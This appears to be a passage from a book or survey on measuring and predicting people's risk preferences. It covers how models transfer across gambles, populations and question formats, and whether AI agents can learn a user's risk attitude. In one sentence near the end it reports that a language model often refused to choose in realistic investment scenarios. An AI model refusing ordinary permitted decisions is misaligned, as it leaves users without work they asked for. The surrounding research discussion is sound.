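A preference model can fail when its assumptions about how people answer are wrong. To find out how often this happens with real people, researchers fit a model to one set of answers and test it on another. The meaning of a success depends on how the two sets differ. Suppose we fit a model to the price list of the student who made six safe choices. If it predicts her choices on a second price list with different payoffs, it has succeeded on new gambles in the same format. If it predicts the price-list choices of her classmates, or of people who answer online, it has succeeded with new people or in a new setting. To succeed in a new format for the same person, it would have to predict how many boxes she takes in the bomb task.

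Most of the well-known successes involve new gambles rather than new formats.

### New gambles in the same format

In 2015 and 2018, researchers held competitions to predict how people choose between two gambles. Laboratory participants chose 25 times between the gambles in each pair, and competitors predicted how often participants chose each gamble in pairs that were not in their models' training data.

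The datasets were too small for most machine learning. The benchmark was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model that combines each gamble's expected value with four simple tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) worked around the lack of data by generating about 100,000 pairs of gambles and training a neural network to copy BEAST's predictions for them. They then adjusted the network slightly to fit the real choices.

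The table shows each model's typical error on the 2015 test gambles, in percentage points. Typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more than small ones.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained only on the competition data | 27 |
| BEAST | 10 |
| Winner of the 2015 competition | 9 |
| Neural network trained to copy BEAST, then adjusted | 7 |

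Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, with an average of 16 people per pair. Each person judged 20 pairs for $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one randomly chosen trial. With 1% of the training data, a network first trained to reproduce BEAST's predictions had a typical error of about 13 points, compared with 20 for a network without that training. With all the data, both had an error of just under 10 points, so starting from the psychological theory no longer helped much.

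Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these pairs to compare theories in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They used a neural network to find the utility curve that best fitted the data, rather than choosing a formula for it. They then relaxed the assumptions of expected utility theory one at a time and checked how often each version predicted which gamble most people chose.

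| What the model allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Any utility curve | 81.4% |
| Any utility curve and any distortion of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Any pattern, including effects of one gamble on how people see the other | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two utility curves and two sets of probability weights | 84.2% |

The model in the last row varies how much it uses each curve depending on both gambles. It does almost as well as the unrestricted network and is much easier to interpret. One of its utility curves shows loss aversion, and one of its sets of weights exaggerates small probabilities, so parts of prospect theory seem to describe some choices better than others.

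These percentages concern groups, so Peterson and colleagues also fitted the mixture model to each participant and tested it on other choices by the same person. Its average squared error was 0.058, a modest improvement on the 0.063 for a version of prospect theory fitted in the same way. Both the training and the test choices were between two described gambles, so we can't tell from these results whether either model could predict what the same person would pay for a gamble.

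### Laboratory students and online workers

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with 1,000 new problems and new participants and got similar results, but both groups answered online. In a later reanalysis, researchers tested whether networks could predict choices in a different setting. They trained some on choices13k and others on the 2015 competition data, which came from students at two Israeli universities, then tested each on the other dataset. In both datasets, the gambles came from the same range of problems and the screens looked much alike.

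The network trained on the students' choices had a typical error of 7 points on the students' test gambles and 17 points on those in choices13k. The networks trained on choices13k, a far larger online dataset, also transferred poorly. They predicted the students' choices less well than a random forest (an average of many simple decision trees) trained on the same online data. Every model did much better on its own dataset than on the others. The average squared error was about 0.007 higher on other datasets' test gambles, enough to raise a typical error of 9 points to about 12.

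To find out why, the researchers looked for features of the gambles that could predict where the two sets of networks would disagree. The most useful features measured how much better one gamble was than the other. The clearest cases involve dominated gambles. One gamble dominates another if, for any sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some sums a better chance. For example, compare these two:

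| Prize | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5% | 10% |
| $14 | 5% | none |
| $90 | none | 5% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

A and B both always pay at least $12, and both have a 90% chance of paying $90 or more. But A is more likely to pay at least $14 and more likely to pay $96. No utility curve that rises with money could make B the better choice, so an attitude to risk can't explain choosing B.

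In 95% of the problems where one gamble dominated the other, students chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. For online workers, the range was 62% to 97%. The online choices were closer to an even split, as they would be if the workers had been less careful.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding two kinds of noise to the network trained on students. They assumed that some online workers guessed and that the rest chose as the students did, only less decisively:

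predicted share = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × q

Here g is the proportion of online workers who guess, and q is the share of the other workers who choose a given gamble. To calculate q, we convert the students' predicted share to log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of share/(1 − share), multiply by a factor f and convert the result back to a share. The values g = 0.28 and f = 0.62 fitted the online data best. If the network predicts that 95% of students will choose a gamble, the log-odds are 2.94. Multiplying by f gives 1.84, which corresponds to a q of 86%. Including the guessers lowers the prediction for the online workers to 76%.

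With these two numbers, the typical error on the online training gambles fell from 16 points to 12. This closed more than half of the gap in squared error between the network trained on students and those trained on online workers. The adjusted network was the best of the models that started from the student data. The same adjustment made predictions for the students worse, as we would expect if the noise was specific to the online workers.

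The data give only the share of choices that went to each gamble, which would be the same whether 28% of the workers guessed throughout or every worker guessed 28% of the time. The students' answers don't necessarily show what people really want, because participants in laboratories also fail to follow instructions. Noise explains only part of the gap.

A network trained on choices13k has to reproduce the noise in the online workers' choices to predict them well. An assistant that treated those predictions as preferences would conclude that people barely care about getting the better of two gambles.

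### New people and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran a broader test with new people and, in most cases, new gambles. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers, one of which covered 30 countries. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 answers. Every answer was a certainty equivalent, so the format hardly changed.

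One study compared two economic models, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts the value of a gamble from the values of similar ones. When trained and tested on the same group, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

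The order changed when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on one group and tested them on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted directly to the test group. A ratio of 1 means that training on other people did not reduce accuracy. The middle 90% of the ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in good cases, but the random forest did much worse in bad ones.

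Andrews and colleagues also showed how to bound a model's error in a group that nobody has studied yet. With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to train on one and test on another, and we can find the value that 95% of the resulting errors do not exceed. Adding a new group would bring the number of pairs to 45 × 44 = 1,980. If the new group is drawn from the same source as the old ones, training on a random old group and testing on the new one is like picking one of these 1,980 pairs at random. The pairs already examined make up 95.6% of them, so the chance that the new error stays within the bound is at least 0.95 × 0.956, or about 91%. Adding a lower bound in the same way gives a range that contains the new error at least 81% of the time. For the ratio of prospect theory's error to the best achievable error in a new group, that range is 1.02 to 2.62.

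The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but only if the new group resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other. That would be doubtful if a pension fund applied a model trained on students to construction workers near retirement. Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting some kinds of group be more common in future than in the past, up to a chosen limit. Whatever the limit, the worst-case upper bound for prospect theory was no higher than the random forest's.

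Andrews and colleagues found that flexible algorithms had trouble mainly when the lotteries changed. In the study of 30 countries, almost everyone priced the same 27 lotteries, so moving from one country to another changed the people but not the lotteries. Across those countries, the algorithms' errors covered nearly the same range as those of the economic models. This is evidence against the idea that flexible algorithms transfer badly because they pick up quirks of the people they are trained on.

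Suppose we know only that people value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $25. An expected utility model fits this with r = 0.5. For a gamble with a 10% chance of $200 and a 90% chance of $100, it predicts a value of about $108. A decision tree trained on only that one value predicts $25 for the new gamble too, although the gamble never pays less than $100. The expected utility model may have the wrong r, but its structure prevents it from valuing a gamble below its lowest payoff or above its highest.

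The same problem appears on a larger scale in the data. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. When Andrews and colleagues trained on one of these groups, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups at once also reduced the forest's disadvantage, probably because the training data then covered a wider range of lotteries.

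This is good evidence for using economic theory when the new gambles lie outside the range of the old ones. It is weaker evidence that the theory measures any individual's risk attitude, because each model made a single prediction per lottery for everyone in a group, and because a bias shared by all certainty equivalents would carry over from group to group undetected.

### A language model trained on many experiments

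Another approach is to train one model on so many tasks that a new task is unlikely to be very different from all of them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and the experiments included gambles as well as tests of memory and learning.

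Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on people whose answers were not in its training data, although other participants in the same experiments were. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted these new people's choices better than psychological models designed for the task. The researchers then tried harder cases: a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with a third option added to the two used in training, and logical reasoning problems, a domain missing from the training data. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the language model it was built from.

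These tests come closer to a change of format than the earlier ones. But different people answered the old and new versions, so the tests don't show whether Centaur could learn one person's risk attitude from her choices and use it to predict her prices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur responds to the meaning of its instructions at all. They replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would obey, but Centaur often still answered as people had under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns elsewhere in the records, such as the sequence of earlier answers.

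This is a harsh test because the altered instructions were unlike anything in the training data. Still, formats often differ in little more than their instructions. The same gamble can appear under "Which gamble would you take?" or "What is the lowest price you would sell it for?" A model that is not sensitive enough to the instructions could predict the answer to one question when people were asked the other.

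### The same decision with more information on the screen

In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) changed only how a decision appeared on the screen. They asked 2,640 people to imagine that they were suppliers with two possible customers. Each participant could offer a promotion to one customer, which would make that customer more likely to buy. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Participants earned more if more customers bought.

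Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only these percentages. The others also saw what each option implied for the total number of sales. The chances of zero, one and two sales were 84.5%, 14.9% and 0.6% if they promoted to A, and 81%, 18% and 1% if they promoted to B. Participants could in principle have calculated these figures from the original percentages, so procedure invariance implies that showing them should make no difference.

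When the promotion would help both customers equally, people tended to choose the one who was already more likely to buy. This tendency was much weaker among those who had seen the totals, but seeing them didn't help participants make more sales.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether a model of one group's choices could predict the other's. They used a computer search to find simple formulas that fitted the choices of people who hadn't seen the totals. The formula they tested uses each customer's chance of buying after the promotion and the size of the increase. The table shows its typical error in predicting how many people chose each option in new problems.

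| Model | People tested | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted without the totals | Had not seen the totals | 18 |
| The same formula | Had seen the totals | 24 |
| The same share predicted for every problem | Had seen the totals | 25 |
| Formula plus a prospect theory term fitted to people who saw the totals | Had seen the totals | 17 |

With the totals on the screen, the formula was hardly better than predicting the same share for every problem. It became accurate again only after Hong and colleagues added a term for the value of the displayed gambles and fitted it to people who had seen them. People who saw the totals made less extreme choices, and part of the improvement may simply come from the added part of the model rescaling the original predictions to match.

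This tests prediction from one display to another, with different people in each group and only average choices to predict. Because the groups were assigned at random, the failure must come from the display, not from a difference in attitudes. Changing the display is also a small change compared with switching from choosing to pricing, since everyone still picked one of two options.

### The same person in a new format

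The strictest test is to fit a model to one person's answers in one format and use it to predict her answers in another. Very few experiments have done this. Researchers more often estimate r separately from each format and compare the estimates.

In *Context Matters*, Zhou and Hey (2017) compared Holt and Laury's price lists, choices between pairs of gambles, the prices people put on gambles, and allocation questions, in which people divide money between possible outcomes. They fitted several theories to the answers and found that estimated risk aversion depended more on the question format than on the theory. A researcher may therefore gain more by choosing a question format that suits the decision than by replacing expected utility theory with a more sophisticated alternative.

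Zhou and Hey point out that a comparison of this kind cannot identify the best method, because nobody knows a person's true risk attitude. A prediction test avoids this problem because we can hide a person's prices, predict them from her choices and measure the error. The prediction should at least beat a guess based on how other people price the gamble. Ideally it would come close to a prediction based on some of her own prices.

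The closest results suggest that many models would fail even the easier comparison. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment, always guessing that people would price the $ bet higher was more accurate than predicting their prices from their choices. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor's predictions of insurance choices were often worse than random guesses.

We can work out roughly why a person's own answers may be worse than no personal information at all. Suppose we put the scores from two formats on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and the scores have a correlation of ρ. If we predict that each person's score in the new format will equal her score in the old one, our typical error is

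√(2 − 2ρ)

If we ignore her answers and predict the average for everyone, our typical error is 1. Using her old score unchanged is therefore an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5. The best simple prediction multiplies her old score by ρ, which moves it towards the average and gives a typical error of

√(1 − ρ²)

The table applies these formulas to three correlations from earlier experiments.

| Formats compared | Correlation | Error with her old score unchanged | Error with her old score multiplied by ρ |
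|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory parameters from different tasks (Pedroni and colleagues, highest value) | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| Choices and stated values (O'Donoghue and colleagues) | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| The two most similar price lists, corrected for random error (Bokern and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

In the first two rows, a model that uses a person's score unchanged in the new format predicts worse than one that treats everybody as average. Even the best simple prediction reduces the error by only 1% and 7%. Prediction is much better in the last row, but that result applies only to two similar lists and to scores without random error. We could approach such scores only by asking each person many times.

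The calculation also understates the error from using the unchanged score, because it assumes that we know the average and spread in both formats. If we carry over r itself and the new format raises everyone's r by half a standard deviation, the error in the second row grows from 1.13 to 1.24. With data from people who have answered in both formats, we could correct for such shifts, estimate ρ and predict how a new person would respond in a format she has never seen. But at a correlation of 0.36, that prediction would still depend mostly on other people's responses.

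## Can an AI agent learn a person's risk attitude and act on it?

An AI agent that books flights or invests savings has to predict what its user would choose and then choose for her. If the prediction depends mostly on other people's answers, the agent's choices will suit the average user. To suit her, the agent needs information about her own risk attitude and has to use it consistently.

### Proxies and tools

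Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an agent. A proxy represents its user and copies her risk attitude as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developers set or tightly limit, and the user picks one she wants. Kate's proxy might learn from her past bookings that she avoids restaurants where she could be turned away. With off-the-shelf tools, she would choose a cautious booking agent from those available.

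Their example of a menu comes from the broker Charles Schwab, which describes three portfolios with 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. According to Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000, $676,000 or $892,000, with largest losses of 14%, 32% and 44%. A customer can compare these figures without knowing anything about r. The firm also limits how much risk she can take by not offering a portfolio entirely in shares.

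A proxy depends on an accurate measurement of its user's risk attitude. A tool also depends on measurement, even if its user knows what she wants, because picking from a menu is an elicitation method, much like choosing one gamble from an ordered list. The students in Holzmeister and Stefan's study looked less risk-averse when choosing from an ordered list than with any of the other three methods. The tool design therefore makes the measurement simpler but doesn't remove the disagreement between methods.

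An agent can learn about its user by observing what she does, following her written instructions or asking her to compare options. To learn her risk attitude, it could ask her to choose between gambles, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using hypothetical ones. They argue that people choose differently when the money is imaginary, and that an assistant's set-up questions would rarely involve real money. They also note that results vary between methods and contexts. When answers are this noisy, a finely tuned model may fit the noise, so a model with a few broad categories may predict better.

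The variation between methods is a stronger objection than the use of imaginary money. In most of the experiments described earlier, imaginary and real money gave similar results for small sums, and a clear gap appeared only with larger payoffs. Self-ratings, the alternative that Clatterbuck and colleagues favour, don't involve real money either.

### Sorting users by a self-rating

Their proposal begins with the German panel's question about willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. The agent uses the answer to put the user in one of five classes. Developers label the possible actions in each domain from very safe to very risky, and the agent picks actions that suit the user's class. This is the example for international flights:

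| Self-rating | Class | Arrives before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent then adjusts to what the user does. If she keeps choosing riskier travel options than her class suggests, it accepts more risk in travel decisions. It might also ask whether a layover was too long. It doesn't apply what it learns about travel to her investments or health.

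In support of a general question, Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmen and colleagues that a single component explains about 60% of the variation in people's risk attitudes across areas of life. This figure follows almost directly from the correlations of about 0.5 between the ratings. If n ratings all correlate at ρ, their main component explains

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of the variation, which is 58% for six ratings with a correlation of 0.5. Because all six are self-ratings, the result shows that people describe themselves fairly consistently, but not that they behave consistently.

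A self-rating of risk attitude can stay the same for months and still be a poor predictor of what someone will do. With a correlation of 0.25 between self-ratings and paid lottery choices, and normal distributions for both, someone who rates herself one standard deviation bolder than average has only about a 60% chance of making bolder lottery choices than average, so an agent that assumed all such users would do so would be wrong about roughly four in ten.

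The proposal would probably work better if an AI travel agent asked about travel and an investment agent asked about money, since ratings for a particular area usually predict behaviour in that area better than general ratings do. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend domain-specific methods elsewhere. Developers would still have to decide which arrival time goes with a rating of 7, just as financial firms have to match scores to portfolios.

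An agent that starts with the wrong class for a person can correct it by learning within a domain, if it makes enough decisions there. This could work for flights if the person flies every month. But she may choose a pension only a few times in her life, so those choices would depend almost entirely on her self-rating.

An agent that treats each domain separately can also miss useful information, such as the link Einav and colleagues found between employees' choices of different kinds of insurance. It could instead apply part of what it learns in one domain to another, giving that evidence more weight when the two domains are more closely correlated.

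Two decisions in the same domain can also differ in format. Suppose an agent watches its user choose between listed insurance policies and then has to estimate the most she would pay for a new one. The agent must use choices to predict a price, and because preference reversals occur between the two, it may get the price wrong even if it keeps domains separate.

Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that sorting users into existing classes may work better than relying on learning alone, but they did not test this.

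### Describing a preference or showing it

A person could tell an agent how she wants it to handle risk, or let it see her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these approaches in an online experiment run with 267 American adults between February and April 2026.

Participants first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs. While they could still see those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents.

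For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. They gave one agent the person's first 13 choices and the other the person's instructions. The table compares how often these agents and several alternatives correctly predicted people's new choices.

| Information used | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
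| Instructions she wrote | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, using expected utility theory with a constant r | 75% |

The agent with past choices did better than the one with instructions by three percentage points, which is only about 0.4 of a question out of 13. The agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of her choices. The agent with past choices predicted 99% of the choices in pairs where one gamble was clearly better, but only about 70% in the others.

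An agent that had seen two past choices from the harder pairs predicted about as well as one given written instructions. Two choices from the easy pairs were not enough, probably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

The instructions that Claude wrote worked nearly as well as the choices themselves, so the relevant information can be put into words. People may have left too much out of their own instructions, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Claude's instructions also worked for another language model, GPT-5.4, which reached 74% with them and 71% with instructions it had written itself.

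The agents' training and test decisions were all choices between two described gambles, and most of the test pairs were slightly altered versions of the training pairs. The 74% result therefore doesn't show that an agent can transfer what it learns to another format. The agent given written instructions did have to turn them into choices, but people wrote those instructions for exactly this kind of choice.

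Ellis and Huang also measured participants' risk attitudes with two investment tasks. They could have tested transfer by having the agents predict how much each person would invest. This would also have shown whether a language model adapts to a new format better than the expected utility formula, which did as well as Claude in the original format.

The agent given past choices had a larger advantage over the one given instructions for people who made more choices like those in Allais's problem. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns per person. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 points for the one given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Careless answers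 could also produce some of the patterns, and would make a person harder to predict with either kind of information.

The agent given past choices predicted better for 46% of people, the agent given instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. So about three-quarters of people conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Before making their new choices, participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among people whose agents didn't tie, 56% picked the better one, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. If all of them had picked the agent given past choices, about 62% would have been right.

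Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was in their expectations. On average, those who delegated to the agent with instructions believed it was better, but it was worse.

These individual comparisons are less reliable than the averages. The two agents made different predictions on about a quarter of the questions (roughly three of the 13), so which agent counted as better could easily depend on one answer. A test with hundreds of questions might have shown that some people who seemed to delegate to the wrong agent had chosen the right one.

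### Recognising a described user's risk level

An agent may know a user's age, job and interests but nothing about how she makes choices. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether two small language models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, could infer a suitable risk attitude from such details. They used short biographies of 400 invented people.

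Each model did three tasks for every person. It classed the person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. It also decided, as that person, how much of $10 to put in American shares rather than government bonds. Finally, it chose between gambles and sure amounts, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. An exponent above 1 in the last row means that the model tended to seek risk when gambling for gains.

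| Result | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Average amount in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent on gains | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Llama classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but when it chose between gambles for them, it acted as if they sought as much risk as the men. An agent may therefore classify its user as cautious and still not choose cautiously for her. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing between gambles was too complex for the models. Larger models may do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did use information about a person when predicting her choices.

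The people were invented and had no real risk attitudes to check against, so the researchers judged the first two tasks by whether the results reproduced known average differences between men and women and between younger and older people. A model could pass this test by applying stereotypes, and it would then misjudge women who take more risk than most men.

Liu and colleagues then trained models to prefer statements that fitted each person's supposed risk level, and report that this improved the models' performance, particularly on complex tasks. But the risk levels came from a model's answers to the classification question, so the training could make a model act consistently with its own guess about someone even if that guess was wrong.

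### Training an agent towards a particular risk attitude

Developers could also choose a target risk attitude and change the model until it acts accordingly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried several ways of doing this with six small open models.

Telling a model to be cautious or aggressive greatly changed its answers to a 13-question survey about financial risk. One version of Llama scored about 26 with neutral instructions, 15 when told to be cautious and 42 when told to be aggressive. Such instructions can shift a model's risk attitude in the intended direction, but they don't specify a particular value of r. When Wang and colleagues instead gave two of the models up to 40 example choices that followed a target utility curve, the models did not get better at predicting further choices.

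This seems to conflict with the finding that two choices helped Claude Opus 4.5. The most likely reason is that Claude was a much more capable model, although the gambles and instructions also differed.

Training a model worked better than giving it examples. Wang and colleagues generated choices from several target curves, including r = 1, r = 0.71 and r = −5, and trained models on them with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained models made the target choice in 85–98% of new pairs, and in 71–94% of cases when they had to pick from four gambles, where guessing would give 25%.

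The effect of training carried over less well to questions outside finance. Self-reported willingness to take financial risks was highest for the model trained with r = −5, but the trained models differed less in their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. This would be useful to a developer who wants to keep domains separate, but a problem for one who wants to give an agent a general risk attitude by training it on gambles.

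The target in this experiment was a formula with a known value of r. With a real user, developers would first have to estimate r, and if two methods gave different values, successful training would not show which was right.

Many AI agents learn from people's comparisons instead of a reward formula. In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) used simple grid worlds to examine whether such agents match their users' risk attitudes. They warn that the comparisons may contain no information about risk and that the training method doesn't explicitly represent risk.

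The following example fits the proof by Skalse and colleagues about rankings. Suppose a person compares two video clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car overtakes a lorry and arrives early, and in the other it waits and arrives late. She prefers the early arrival, but the clip doesn't show how likely a crash was, so the agent can't learn from her answer whether she would accept that risk.

### Does an agent's own risk-taking hold steady?

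An agent that learns its user's risk attitude still has to apply it consistently. If its behaviour changes with the wording of a question, it will match its user in some decisions but not others. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for such changes: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In every task, the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds.

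They tested how format affected three of these models and Grok 4.6. The models chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They answered by multiple choice, in free text or in a structured data format. The researchers also swapped the order of the two options and presented the sure amounts either all together or one at a time. The table shows the largest resulting change in each model's certainty equivalent, in tokens.

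| Model | Answer format | Order of options | Amounts together or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the models barely changed. Opus 5 was the least steady, although the paper's text calls it more stable than the others.

However, a model can be steady without being able to match a user's risk attitude. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on the wording. A model that did this for Kate would consistently fail to account for her dislike of risk. Researchers would have to give it information about her and repeat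 the test to find out whether it could be equally steady at her level of risk aversion.

Larger changes to the task had more effect. When the average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept to avoid the risk rose from about 5% to 15%, which corresponds to an increase in r from roughly 0.4 to 1.1. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral. Many people also become more cautious with larger sums, so this could suit some users. But a user who tested an agent with $100 would not learn how it would handle her pension.

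Mikaelson and colleagues also asked the models to choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer, but gave no description of the person. Kimi K3 valued a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens at 7.76 tokens when choosing for a human and 9.60 for itself. Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were also more cautious for a human than for themselves. The other four models showed no meaningful difference. A new user could therefore get a cautious or a risk-neutral agent, depending on the model it runs on.

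Realistic descriptions changed some models' behaviour as well. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 scenarios, where it would give up more than 20% of the expected value for a sure outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios, but were strongly risk-averse when investing teachers' pensions. The newer Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

Caution may be appropriate with pensions. Opus 5 explained that low returns could harm retired teachers who had not agreed to the risk. A model's explanation may not be its real reason for choosing, but this one is sensible and doesn't apply to a gamble over tokens. Still, developers who used plain gambles to tune an agent to a user's r could not assume that the agent would keep to that r when investing her savings.

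In these tests, even the free-text answers were choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble. The steady answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore don't show that the prices they would put on gambles would agree with their choices, or that they would treat a 5% chance consistently with a 50% one.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied social preferences across a larger change of task. They told language models to act as people with different priorities, such as their own payoff or the environment. The models took standard tests of these preferences and played three games in which private and shared interests conflicted. The test results did not consistently predict choices in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in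 the others. If the same is true of risk, developers would learn more about how an agent will invest by watching it make similar investments than by giving it a list of gambles.

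## Which of a person's conflicting answers should a model follow?

An AI agent can handle risk consistently and still not do what its user wants, because the user's answers may conflict. The woman who prices an even chance of $100 at $45 makes choices that imply it is worth only $25 to her. If her assistant has to choose between that gamble and a sure $35, it should take the $35 according to her choices but the gamble according to her price, so its developers need a reason to trust one answer over the other.

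### Correcting for mistakes

Many economists assume that a person has one true preference and that her answers conflict because she makes mistakes. On this view, if we can model the mistakes, we can remove them and act on the preference that remains. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

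Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a detailed version of this approach in 2001. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about uncertain health outcomes. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory to his answers, then removes the extra weight on losses and replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones. She uses the remaining utility curve to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility.

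When the choice involves money, an adviser who uses this method can go against what someone says she wants. A woman who values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 5% chance as 10% would pay $8 for a ticket with a 5% chance of winning $100. The adviser would value the ticket at $5 and refuse to buy it for her.

The approach is most convincing when we can tell that someone has made a mistake. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less, so an assistant that copied their choices would waste their money. An assistant that copied the online workers who picked dominated gambles would waste their money too.

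Infante and colleagues accept this but argue that most conflicts are different, because nothing outside the person's mind shows which answer is right. They cite an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and could sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Receiving a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

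To test whether a true preference must exist, they imagine a man called Joe who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better overall. If he then takes whichever is at the front, he breaks no rule of good reasoning. So even if we removed all of Joe's mistakes, we might not find a preference that is independent of the display.

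The same problem arises with probabilities. In Allais's questions, people read that one outcome has a 1% chance and would repeat that figure if asked, yet they choose as if they had the odds wrong. Infante and colleagues conclude that the approach assumes there is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology, and that psychologists have found no evidence of one.

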